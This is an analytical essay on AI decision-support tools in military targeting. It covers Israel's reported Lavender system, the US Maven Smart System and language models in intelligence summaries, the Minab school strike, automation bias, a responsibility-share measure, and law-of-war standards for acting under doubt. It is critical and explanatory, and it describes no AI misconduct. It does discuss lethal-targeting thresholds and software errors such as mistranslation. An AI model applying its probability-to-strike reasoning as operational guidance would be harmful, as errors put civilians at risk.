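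Error rates this low are hard to confirm. At the lowest rate in the table, a test on 100,000 people known to be innocent would produce an average of 0.5 false alarms, so a test that produced none would be only weak evidence that the rate is that low.

Militants make up a much larger share of the population in Gaza than in the example, so the officers' 90 percent figure is at least arithmetically possible. If Hamas's military wing had 30,000 members, they were 1.3 percent of residents, compared with 0.01 percent in the example. Wrongly marking 3,700 of the roughly 2.27 million other residents is a false-alarm rate of about 0.16 percent. At the same rate, a system screening 50 million phone users would flag about 80,000 innocent people.

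Whether a list is good enough depends on what happens to the people it flags. A list that is one-third correct could be very valuable for choosing whose records analysts read next, because only one in 10,000 people picked at random would be a member, but it would be indefensible as a list of people to kill. The danger increases when a list made to guide analysts is later used to choose whom to kill, as the officers say happened when Lavender went from an auxiliary tool to a source of approved targets.

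### The comparison with criminal justice

Deeks expected militaries to adopt tools like the risk scores that American courts and police already used. Courts use such scores to help decide whether to release an arrested person on bail or send a convicted one to prison. Police use similar predictions to decide where to patrol and to identify people likely to be involved in a crime. Armies that fight groups such as al-Qaeda have a comparable problem, because their enemies wear no uniform and soldiers must infer people's affiliations and intentions from indirect evidence. Deeks noted in a footnote that Israel had many AI companies and large amounts of data on the people it was fighting.

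She thought careful use of these scores could reduce human bias and bring more of the available information into each decision. She also expected the military to have the same problems with poor data, bias and secrecy as the courts, but with less outside supervision. Military operations are already hard for outsiders to examine, and an algorithm's predictions can be hard to explain. She called this combination the "double black box". She proposed that the military publish how, when, why and on what legal basis it uses predictive algorithms.

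Deeks notes that police predictions may identify someone as likely to be either the perpetrator or the victim of a crime, because both often have the same contacts. The errors the officers attributed to Lavender resemble this. A militant's brother has many of the militant's contacts, so software that relies on patterns of communication can show that the two are close without showing that both are fighters.

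Her comparison fits detention better than killing. The United States held at least 150,000 people in Afghanistan and Iraq and repeatedly had to decide whom to release. A detainee with a wrong score is still alive at the next review, when new evidence can lead to release. A defendant on bail can also dispute the score through a lawyer, and the court eventually learns whether the defendant returned for trial. Nobody on a target list has either protection, so a score needs stronger safeguards before it can influence an air strike than before it can influence a bail hearing.

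### Would unaided analysts do better?

The best argument for such scores is that people make mistakes too. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The IDF told the Washington Post, in a statement carried by the NZ Herald, that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to bystanders and made a human-led process more accurate. An analyst working alone may also miss a record that would clear someone, while software can search all the records.

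*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, agrees that likelihood scores could make targeting more transparent and accurate, but only if analysts and commanders understand how the model reached its result and corroborate it with other intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources. Phone signals would not independently corroborate a Lavender rating if they had already contributed to it.

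Others doubt that the tools improved accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. The Jerusalem Post reports that senior Israeli officers disagreed about the quality of AI-derived intelligence and about whether the AI's recommendations received enough scrutiny.

Software with a lower error rate than analysts can still put more people on a target list by mistake, because it can make the list much longer. If analysts wrongly identify 20 percent of 50 targets, they list 10 people by mistake, while software that is wrong about 10 percent of 37,000 lists 3,700. The scholars Renic and Schwarz, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024), argue that such systems are meant to expand the number of targets, not to refine it. To defend its use of scores, the IDF therefore has to show both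 that scores with human checks are wrong less often than analysts about the same people and that the additional people were worth attacking.

A fair test of accuracy would randomly sample people from both above and below the threshold. Some analysts would assess them from the intelligence alone, and others would also see the rating. A separate panel, unaware of either group's results, would then determine who was a member from evidence that neither group had used, such as captured membership records. Each group would need to assess about 700 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10 and 15 percent. The test should report results by rating, since an average could hide many mistakes near the threshold.

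Tests on names would miss errors in locating people. To find those, the military would need to record who died in each strike and whether the target was among them. According to Abraham's sources, the army stopped making these checks for junior militants to save time. If so, it lost the evidence that could show whether its statistical approach worked.

The IDF may still have a record of how many names analysts rejected, which could help decide between the two accounts. If analysts examined every name independently and about a tenth of the names were wrong, they should have rejected roughly one in ten. If they rejected almost nobody except women, the examination was probably the 20-second check that B. described. The IDF could publish the rejection rate and the dates when the threshold changed without revealing sources or names.

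## Maven Smart System and the speed of approval

Lavender reportedly only rated people, while the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting platform, covers almost everything from finding a target to observing the strike. The government owns the platform, and the data company Palantir develops it (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Maven combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps.

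Maven has spread quickly. A Pentagon official said in September that more than 100,000 personnel used it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves.

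### From a detection to a strike

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a targeting scenario that the Pentagon has demonstrated in public. The user selects a target that the AI has detected and compares nearby aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then picks one, orders the strike and follows the result on surveillance feeds.

In a video that Palantir posted in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed how Maven identifies a possible target and moves it into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Before Maven, he said, people moved detections by hand through eight or nine systems (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Maven also suggests which unit should attack, from what direction and with which munitions, according to the Arms Control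 Association.

Nominating a detected truck for attack requires judging whose truck it is. In the demonstrations, a user nominates a target by selecting an item or moving it along, and it isn't clear what the user has to check first.

It is also unclear from the demonstrations whether users see a probability. CSIS describes no step in which a user reads a percentage or score for an object or a person, but one could still be on the screen, because detectors normally compute a score. Maven's known accuracy figures cannot replace such a score, since they are averages for recognising objects. If the screen shows only a marker and the word "target", then Maven, like the map that the Army's squad drones use, gives a hostility label without any indication of doubt.

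### What language models added

Project Maven, the programme behind the platform, began with software that recognised objects in drone video. But much intelligence is text, and Terrill reports that the military now uses Maven to process about six million pages a day. Language models do part of this work. People familiar with the system told the BBC that data from Maven went to Anthropic's Claude and other language models. The models helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of the BBC story.

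Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Project Maven, says in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that more than 179 data feeds flow into the system. She says it could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, and 5,000 afterwards.

"Process" could mean finding a target, writing it up or getting it approved. The Pentagon says it used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran, or about 500 a day. The 5,000 figure is therefore probably a capacity rather than a count of attacks.

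Language models also make mistakes that are harder to notice than a blurred image, because a mistranslated sentence can read as smoothly as a correct one. Heidy Khlaaf, whose institute made the kill-chain feature with Airwars, gives an example from Israel's use of such models. A model translating intercepted Arabic mistranslated a word for "payment" as "payload", and people ended up on a target list, though someone caught the mistake. A one-page report can also omit its sources' doubts. If four of them wrote "possibly" and the summary leaves the word out, the superior reads a firm conclusion and has no number showing how uncertain it is.

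Claude is no longer part of the system. Anthropic objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, a spokesperson confirms that the department has stopped using Anthropic's products. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the department now relies on models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and on open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. According to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, Sankar said the change had not disrupted operations. But a user who had learned which of Claude's summaries to doubt would have to learn this again for a new model, because it will make different mistakes.

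### Seconds per target

Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who distrusted the software at first but came to trust it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea of why the software had selected them. This is one man's experience, and it isn't clear whether he was in combat or on an exercise. Frequent acceptance also doesn't prove misuse in Bryant's sense if the aid is good. It is more worrying that he couldn't see the reasons for the suggestions, because without them he had no way to tell good ones from bad.

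Going by Sankar's figures, a person may have little time to look at each target. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for one day used to take 50 people two weeks, and now takes one person four hours. If two weeks means ten eight-hour days, the 50 people spent four hours of work on each strike. One person working for four hours has about 14 seconds for each, less than the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer said he spent on a name from Lavender. The comparison is rough, because Sankar was describing planning, and other people may check the targets before or afterwards.

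As with Lavender, such a short review is partly a choice. Checking 5,000 targets a day for ten minutes each would take about 830 hours of work, and the US military could find the little over 100 people needed to do that in eight-hour shifts.

The military replies that people remain in charge. "AI is not making lethal decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. He also said that AI cuts work that took hours or days to seconds.

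Critics mostly accept that a person gives the order, but they doubt that the person knows enough by then to refuse. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses made this argument in Washington on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. They said that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions that AI supports. A week later, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) described a letter in which Democratic lawmakers told defence officials they were concerned that their department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that faulty operations may have resulted.

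Adding more approvers helps only if they look at different evidence. Suppose three people review each target in turn, and each would catch half of the mistakes alone. If they work from separate evidence, one mistake in eight gets through. If they all read the same record, the second and third may catch nothing that the first missed, in which case half of the mistakes get through. A commander who makes every final decision from that same record can therefore add little protection.

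### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and some other counts are higher. The available evidence points to an old database error that people failed to catch under time pressure, although many people immediately suspected that AI had chosen the school.

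The school's land was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings by 2018. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The database still listed the site as an IRGC facility in 2026.

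Most of this comes from a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials, as Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relates. Some of them knew the Pentagon's internal inquiry, which the Pentagon has not released. They listed several causes:

- The order for an overwhelming opening attack, with more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, left less time to finalise targets.
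- Maven helped staff to compress much of the work on target lists from hours into minutes.
- The Pentagon had cut the teams that map where civilians are, and no member of those teams reviewed the site.
- Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence, and it did not.

Only the second and fourth causes involve Maven. Neither implies that it malfunctioned or picked the school, and Zee News notes that there is no evidence of either. The officials say that people assumed the software was performing a check that it wasn't.

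Palantir rejects even that, telling Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". In Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*, Sankar says that the Bloomberg reporting is wrong and that human error is the likely cause, but advises people to wait for the final investigation. In March, the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. The two explanations overlap, because relying on software for a check that it doesn't do is a human error. They differ on whether anyone at Central Command did so, which the Pentagon could settle by publishing its inquiry. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm at the school. A UN-backed fact-finding mission has since found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to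 Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

"IRGC facility" was in effect a hostility label for a building, and it had no expiry date. If 2 percent of listed sites changed use each year and nobody updated the list, an entry that was certainly right in 2016 would have only an 82 percent chance of being right in 2026. The 2 percent is invented, but at any realistic rate, a ten-year-old entry would be noticeably less reliable than a new one. Showing the date of the last confirmed evidence beside each target would make old entries easy to spot and wouldn't require AI.

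Better software might also have helped. After the strike, Palantir built tools that recheck the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with them told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Such a tool could have detected the football pitch if it had recent images, but it could not have found the analyst's note in a system it wasn't connected to.

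### Checks for nearby civilians

Palantir already had a feature meant to protect civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes its Collateral Concern Check Framework, which makes operators search for schools, hospitals and housing within a certain distance of a proposed target. The search always covers the No Strike List, the military's worldwide list of protected sites. Commanders choose any other data sets, the search radius and how many times the check runs.

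Because the No Strike List can be out of date, Palantir's engineers want to add more recent sources, such as phone locations, photos from social media and reports from aid workers. People could not read all of that at the speed of a modern campaign, so an optional AI tool scans it for signs of civilians, and users confirm or reject what it finds. Confirmed findings can then go into the check.

This is a much better use for an uncertain detector than marking enemies, because its mistakes do less harm. Wrongly reporting civilians in a warehouse loses the force some time or an opportunity, while marking a farmer as a fighter may get him killed. A designer can therefore set the threshold for a civilian warning very low and accept many false alarms. But users who have rejected 50 false warnings may reject the next one out of habit, which could get civilians killed just as clicking "accept" out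 of habit could.

A school that appears on none of the check's lists won't trigger a warning. The commander can also choose a small radius and few data sets, and the screen would still record a completed check. It isn't publicly known whether anyone ran the check on the Minab site, or what it would have found.

The broader argument for such software is that slow targeting also has drawbacks. David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general, told the magazine that approving a target in Syria in 2015 could take more than 45 days, partly because some targets required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. He supports using these tools in that kind of war. He would not use them in a war with China, where targets could number thousands a day, because he expects the main targets to be far from civilians. An unnamed defence official disagreed and warned that speed in such a war would put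 civilians at much higher risk. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a non-profit group, thinks AI could improve the military's record but sees a tension between its speed and checking thoroughly who lives near a target.

The magazine also describes a pilot's decision to hold fire that no civilian check would have produced. In 2010 Houston Cantwell was flying an F-16 over an Afghan town when fighters in its buildings fired on an Army convoy. The rules allowed him to bomb them, but he could see that no vehicles were exploding, and he worried about the people next door, so he and his wingman held fire. A gunship with more suitable weapons dealt with the fighters 15 minutes later. Software could have shown him what stood next door, but he also needed time and a commander who would accept a decision not to strike.

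There is little evidence on whether Maven has reduced harm in practice. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, examined its early use in Somalia and found more civilian harm after its introduction and no evidence that it had made strikes safer. That counts against the strongest claims for the software, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because deaths could also rise if a force carries out more strikes or changes its rules. Separating these causes would require knowing which strikes used AI, and the military may not know. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that when asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024, the department said it could not determine whether AI was involved.

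### Who follows a machine's advice

No public experiment has tested Maven's users. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports the largest relevant experiment. About 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or enemy, with advice from a machine or a human analyst in some conditions. The young civilians whom Kahn and colleagues later compared with West Point cadets appear to come from this sample.

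People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to avoid the machine's advice. Automation bias was greatest among people who knew a little about AI, and levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on how hard the task was, how far people trusted AI in general, and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

Manson's targeter, who began as a sceptic and ended up accepting everything, fits this pattern. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to Maven could do harm by leading wary users to trust it. However, Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at a single point in time and didn't teach anyone, so their experiment can't show what a course would do.

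The newer tests on military personnel are more reassuring, since wrong advice seldom swayed the West Point or Australian cadets. But the cadets could all see the aircraft or the person. A Maven user may start from the machine's suggestion and have no independent view of the target. That makes wrong advice harder to resist, so these experiments probably understate how often it would sway a Maven user.

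### Measuring the operator's share

One can also ask how much difference the operator makes to what happens. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure based on entropy, the standard mathematical measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event with a certain outcome has none. Let $Y$ be the software's label for an object, "target" or "not a target", and $Z$ the outcome, which is whether the force attacks it. The operator's share of responsibility is

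$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

The denominator is the total uncertainty about the outcome, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the label. The operator's share is zero if the label fully determines the outcome and 100 percent if the label gives no information about it.

Suppose the software labels half of all objects "target", and the operator follows either label with probability $q$. Half of the objects then come under attack, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit and the share is

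$$-q \log_2 q - (1-q) \log_2 (1-q)$$

| How often the operator follows the label | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 100 percent |
| 80 percent | 72 percent |
| 90 percent | 47 percent |
| 99 percent | 8 percent |
| 100 percent | 0 percent |

As operators overrule the software less often, their share of the responsibility falls slowly at first and then very fast. An operator who overrules it once in five cases still has most of the responsibility, while one who does so once in a hundred has hardly any, even though both have the same button and the same legal authority.

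Douer and Meyer then calculated the human's share for a perfectly rational operator. It depends mainly on how well the human and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. If the machine's sensitivity ($d'$, the measure from the Canadian experiments) is more than twice the human's, the human's share drops below 20 percent, because a rational operator mostly follows the more accurate machine. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is between about 40 and 80 percent. In the model, the share is the same whether the operator must approve each attack or can only stop it.

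The human's share rises when the operator and the designers weigh mistakes differently. In one example with a far superior machine, a large difference raised the share from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. An operator who puts much more weight on avoiding civilian deaths than the designers did has good reason to refuse some of the machine's targets, however accurate it is.

Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". This seriously weakens Hegseth's and Cooper's reply, because a person can make every final decision and still contribute almost nothing to the result. But the argument applies to Maven only if users rarely overrule the system, and the military has not published how often they do.

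The measure captures an operator's influence, not good judgement. An operator who ignored the software and tossed a coin would score 100 percent, and one who did the opposite of what it recommended 99 percent of the time would score 8 percent, the same as the one who obeyed. Because the measure is an average over many cases, it can't show who was to blame for a particular strike. It also leaves out the people who chose the data, set the threshold or decided how many targets to attack.

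The result also depends heavily on which objects one counts. Suppose a targeter accepts 99 percent of the 5,000 targets in a queue. The software has labeled every object in the queue "target", so knowing the label removes no uncertainty about the targeter's decisions, and the targeter's share is 100 percent. If the count also includes 95,000 objects that the software examined and did not flag, none of which anyone attacked, the share falls to 1.4 percent, although the targeter has done the same work. The second figure better reflects the targeter's role, because the software did most of the choosing before the queue appeared.

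Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model leaves out time, which may be its most important omission for Maven. A targeter who studies every object for an hour and agrees with the software 99 percent of the time gets the same share of responsibility as one who agrees just as often after 14 seconds.

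## What the law of war requires when there is doubt

"Hostile" is not a legal category of person. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, write that a force may attack members of the enemy's armed forces, except medical and religious staff. In their view, it may also attack any member of an organised armed group. Everyone else is a civilian. A force may attack civilians only while they are taking a direct part in the hostilities, for example by going to bury a bomb beside a road. A combatant stops being a lawful target after surrendering or when too badly wounded to fight.

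The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which publishes guidance on the law of war, takes a narrower view of which members of an armed group are targets. It counts only those with a continuous combat function, so a group's cook or clerk keeps a civilian's protection.

Rules of engagement usually also allow soldiers to use force in self-defence against anyone who shows hostile intent, meaning an imminent threat of force, whichever side that person belongs to. Wolf (2025) explains in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that commanders can also declare a whole group hostile, and soldiers may then attack its members as soon as they have identified them. In one army's orders, "hostile" can therefore describe either a person's membership of a group or what that person is about to do.

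A label that merges these grounds cannot tell a soldier which one applies, and it may include people whom none of them covers. Suppose software labels a lone man 59 percent likely to be hostile, and that the figure breaks down as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Who he might be | Chance | May the force attack him? |
|---|---|---|
| A fighter in an armed group | 15 percent | Yes |
| A member of the group with no combat role | 10 percent | Disputed |
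| A civilian on his way to plant a bomb | 14 percent | Yes, while he is doing it |
| A civilian who helped the enemy last month | 20 percent | No |
| Anyone else | 41 percent | No |

The man is 59 percent likely to be "hostile" but only 39 percent likely to be a lawful target, or 29 percent on the ICRC's view.

The legal ground for targeting someone also determines how long a label stays valid. Membership lasts until the person leaves the group. Direct participation makes a civilian a target only "for such time" as it continues, and lawyers disagree about when that time starts and ends. Last month's phone records might support an estimate of membership, but they are weak evidence of what a man is doing this afternoon.

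### The rule on doubt and the duty to check

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on targeting, when there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, that person "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) has a similar rule for homes, schools and other places that normally serve civilians. The treaty binds 174 states but not the United States. Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, argues in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the rule on people is also customary law, which arises from general practice and binds every state.

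Neither article defines how much doubt triggers the presumption. At the conference that drafted the treaty, Belgium and Britain proposed that the presumption should end once there were reasonable grounds to think the person was about to commit a hostile act. Australia proposed that it should last until someone had established the person's status. According to Schmitt and Schauss, the conference rejected both amendments.

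Article 57 also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military one. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025) quotes the ICRC's 1987 commentary on this article, which requires planners to call for more information even when there is only slight doubt, and to order reconnaissance if necessary. If the soldier with the 59 percent alert can send the drone back safely in the twelve minutes he has, the law therefore requires him to investigate further before anyone attacks, which is also the option with the lowest expected loss.

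The presumption that a school is not in military use applies only when there is doubt, so the duty to check targets matters most when nobody has any. The American database listed the school at Minab as a military facility, and a planner who trusted that entry had no reason to apply the presumption. Only a fresh check could have given the planner reason to doubt the entry.

### The 2023 change to the American manual

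Until 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. The July 2023 revision reversed that position. Voss (2023) compares the two versions in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War*. Under the revised manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. For example, they must presume that a person is a civilian if nothing indicates that the person belongs to the armed forces.

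The revised manual still allows attacks despite some doubt. The decision-maker must act in good faith on the information available, take feasible precautions to verify the target and try to reduce harm to civilians. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the danger to civilians if the decision is wrong, the danger to friendly forces and the military advantage. A new section on verification suggests gathering more information and reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals. Such a review might have caught the outdated entry for Minab.

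Voss thinks the amount of evidence a commander needs has probably not changed. The old text gave an unidentified person no presumed status and the new one presumes the person is a civilian, but under both a commander needs information indicating that the target is lawful. The new presumption may still influence how people think. Software could reinforce it by showing every unidentified person as a presumed civilian, whereas the standard military map symbols begin with "pending" and "unknown".

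Whether a commander has complied depends on what "good faith" means. The manual calls for an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective, and its next lines refer to what is reasonable in the circumstances. Voss reads the two together as requiring a belief that is both honest and reasonable. But the law professor Geoffrey Corn has pointed out that one could also read the standard as purely subjective. On that reading, a commander who sincerely mistook 59 percent for near certainty would have complied.

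Wolf's article still cited the July 2023 text in November 2025, but the presumption may no longer have been in force by late 2026. Anyone relying on the presumption would need to check the current edition.

### Four readings of "doubt"

Read literally, Article 50(1) would forbid an attack whenever any real doubt remained. It would forbid a strike whether the label showed 59 percent or 99 percent. In 2023 Voss wrote that no authority or scholar held this view, and Schmitt and Schauss object that states have never fought this way. The literal reading would also forbid almost any attack based on an accurately reported probability, because estimates about people almost never reach 100 percent.

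Under a more widely held view, the test is what a reasonable commander would believe. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took this approach in its 2003 Galić judgment, holding that a force must not attack a person when it is not reasonable, given the attacker's circumstances and information, to believe that the person is a combatant. Under Britain's military manual, people get the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt", and this rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. A 41 percent chance of being wrong looks like substantial doubt, though a British commander whose soldiers were in danger might invoke the duty to protect them.

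Adil Haque, a law professor whose work Schmitt and Schauss summarise, makes this test more demanding. The evidence that someone is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that they are not, and it must be strong enough to justify that belief. Odds of 59 to 41 are about 1.4 to 1, which is hardly a clear margin. Haque also requires more certainty when the suspected fighters pose less of a threat. In one of his examples, a soldier sees three armed men. If they pose no immediate threat, the soldier should be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents before attacking. If they are about to attack a similar number of people, reasonable confidence is enough, and if they threaten many more, a reasonable belief is enough. Three men about to ambush a platoon would fall into the last group, but the soldier can't tell from the tablet's 59 percent whether they are planning an ambush.

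Another possible standard is the balance of evidence, which any label above 50 percent would satisfy. Corn would apply it to civilians suspected of taking a direct part in hostilities. He would accept less proof for military personnel and equipment in a conventional battle, and require something like "clear and convincing" proof for unconventional targets far from active fighting. The same 59 percent label could therefore be enough to justify a strike on a suspected bomb-layer near the front but not on one in a distant country.

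This standard is hard to apply to a hostility label because the label includes the base rate. In an area where 60 percent of groups are hostile, well-calibrated software would label a group 60 percent likely to be hostile if its location were the only information available. A force could then attack the group on the balance of evidence. But the American manual requires commanders to presume civilian status when they have no information indicating otherwise, and the ICRC's study of customary law warns against automatically attacking anyone who looks dubious. The evidence being weighed must therefore be about the particular person, and a single percentage doesn't show how much of that evidence there is. A label of 59 percent requires evidence about 70 times as common among hostile groups as among harmless ones if the base rate is 2 percent, but only about twice as common if the base rate is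 40 percent.

Schmitt and Schauss reject any fixed threshold. They argue that the more valuable a target is, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept, and they express this as a formula:

$$V_{DE} \times P_{DE} > V_{UH} \times P_{UH}$$

On the left is the value of the military effect the attacker wants, multiplied by the probability of achieving it. On the right is the weight of the harm if the target turns out to be protected, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Each probability has parts:

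$$P_{DE} = P_{TI} \times P_{KD} \times N_{KD} \qquad P_{UH} = P_{TM} \times P_{KD}$$

Here $P_{TI}$ is the probability that the identification is right, $P_{TM}$ the probability that it is wrong, and $P_{KD}$ the probability that the attack kills the person. $N_{KD}$ measures how far the death would bring about the wanted effect. It is low if, say, a dead commander's deputy would take over at once. A person is equally vulnerable to a bomb whether he is a fighter or a farmer, so $P_{KD}$ cancels out. If the 59 percent label is the probability that the man is a lawful target, the condition becomes

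$$0.59 \times N_{KD} \times V_{DE} > 0.41 \times V_{UH}$$

The military value, after the discount for $N_{KD}$, must exceed about 0.7 times the weight of the harm. Killing an enemy leader at a decisive moment might meet this condition, while killing a junior fighter might not.

Schmitt and Schauss warn against using the formula as a calculator, since nobody can put exact numbers on these values. They mean it as a way of thinking, and leave commanders to judge when they are certain enough. Taken at face value, though, the formula would make a man labeled 20 percent likely to be hostile a lawful target if the value of killing him were more than four times the harm of a mistake. Schmitt and Schauss accept that speculation can never justify an attack, but that limit would not rule out this one, because a well-supported estimate of 20 percent is not speculation.

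That seems hard to reconcile with the other authorities. Galić requires a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant, and the American manual requires an honest belief that the target is a military objective. A commander who accepts the 20 percent figure believes that the man is probably a civilian. A target's value can affect how much certainty is enough, but it should therefore not lower the requirement below 50 percent.

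The table applies each reading to three labels for one person, assuming that "hostile" means "a lawful target":

| Reading | 20 percent | 59 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any real doubt bars an attack | No | No | No |
| A reasonable commander must believe it | No | Doubtful | Probably yes |
| The balance of evidence decides | No | Yes | Yes |
| The certainty required varies (Schmitt and Schauss) | If the value is over 4 times the harm | If over 0.7 times | If over 0.1 times |

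For the three men on the trail, the readings differ less than they appear to in the table, because Article 57 requires a second look under all of them if one is feasible. The readings lead to different answers when the drone has crashed or the men are about to disappear, and someone has to decide on the 59 percent alone.

Article 50 also concerns "a person", not a group. If the label means that at least one of three independent men is hostile, each man is only 26 percent likely to be hostile. An attack on all three would then be unlawful under every reading except that of Schmitt and Schauss, which would allow it only if the value of killing each man were almost three times the harm of a mistake.

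### The case against a numerical threshold

*Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (Articles of War, 2026), by the law professors Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, gives reasons for caution about legislating a rule such as "no attack below 90 percent". They argue that judgements about who is a target and how much harm is acceptable depend on context that statistical software handles badly and does not show to its users. They also fear that probabilistic assessments widen the range of people who count as targets, giving a force more targets but not necessarily more accurate ones.

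From 2011, US forces used similar numbers, called "non-combatant casualty cut-off values", which set how many expected civilian deaths a commander could accept before a strike needed higher-level approval. The values determined only who had to approve a strike and were not meant to define what was lawful. But a commander with a limit of ten may start to think of nine deaths as acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped the values from its doctrine by 2018.

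This objection is strong if a score of 90 percent is enough to permit an attack, because a score of 91 would then end the discussion. It is weaker if 90 percent is only a minimum, because a commander would still be free, and obliged, to refuse a target at 95. Some users would probably come to treat the minimum as permission anyway, so the wording and training would matter. Leaving numbers out of the law also doesn't remove them from the software. Officers reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold when they ran short of targets, and there was no public standard for judging it.

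Numerical thresholds may become part of the law even if no treaty adopts them. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, expects levels of statistical certainty fixed in advance to replace the reasonable commander standard. Programmers need exact parameters, so states will have to specify what they have so far left vague. He thinks these parameters are more likely to influence human decisions too than to remain a special regime for computers.

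Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities depends partly on intent, which software can only infer from behaviour. Vestner expects states to define in advance which patterns of behaviour count as direct participation, much as in "signature strikes", where a force attacks people whose activities fit a profile without knowing who they are. A precise rule would be easier to criticise than an officer's intuition, but only if the state published it.

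### The case for stating uncertainty

Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, is concerned with how uncertainty gets lost between analysts and commanders. Under American intelligence standards, "likely" and "probable" cover events with a probability as low as 55 percent. An analyst could therefore correctly describe the three men as "probably hostile" based on the 59 percent label, and a commander who took the phrase to mean 85 percent would not notice the misunderstanding.

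The standards also separate how likely something is from how confident the analyst is in that judgement, though Voss notes that analysts sometimes mix the two. Operations staff use different terms, such as "reasonably certain", and the Pentagon has recognised the need to standardise the two vocabularies. Voss also describes a common mental shortcut in which people either accept evidence of doubtful accuracy completely or reject it. A label that reads only "hostile" has a similar effect because it leaves out the uncertainty.

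In a drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, American forces killed three adults and seven children after mistaking an aid worker for a member of Islamic State about to carry out a suicide attack. The officer who approved the strike had heard that the strike team was "beyond reasonably certain" it had found the right vehicle. The Air Force's inspector general later found that confirmation bias had contributed to the mistake.

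A number might have prompted the officer to ask what doubt remained. But the same team, making the same mistake, could just as easily have reported 95 percent. A figure helps only if it is based on something other than the team's conviction. Voss therefore asks analysts to also describe the quality of their sources, separate facts from assumptions and name the other explanations that fit. In Kabul, a list of innocent reasons for the man's movements would probably have been more useful than a percentage.

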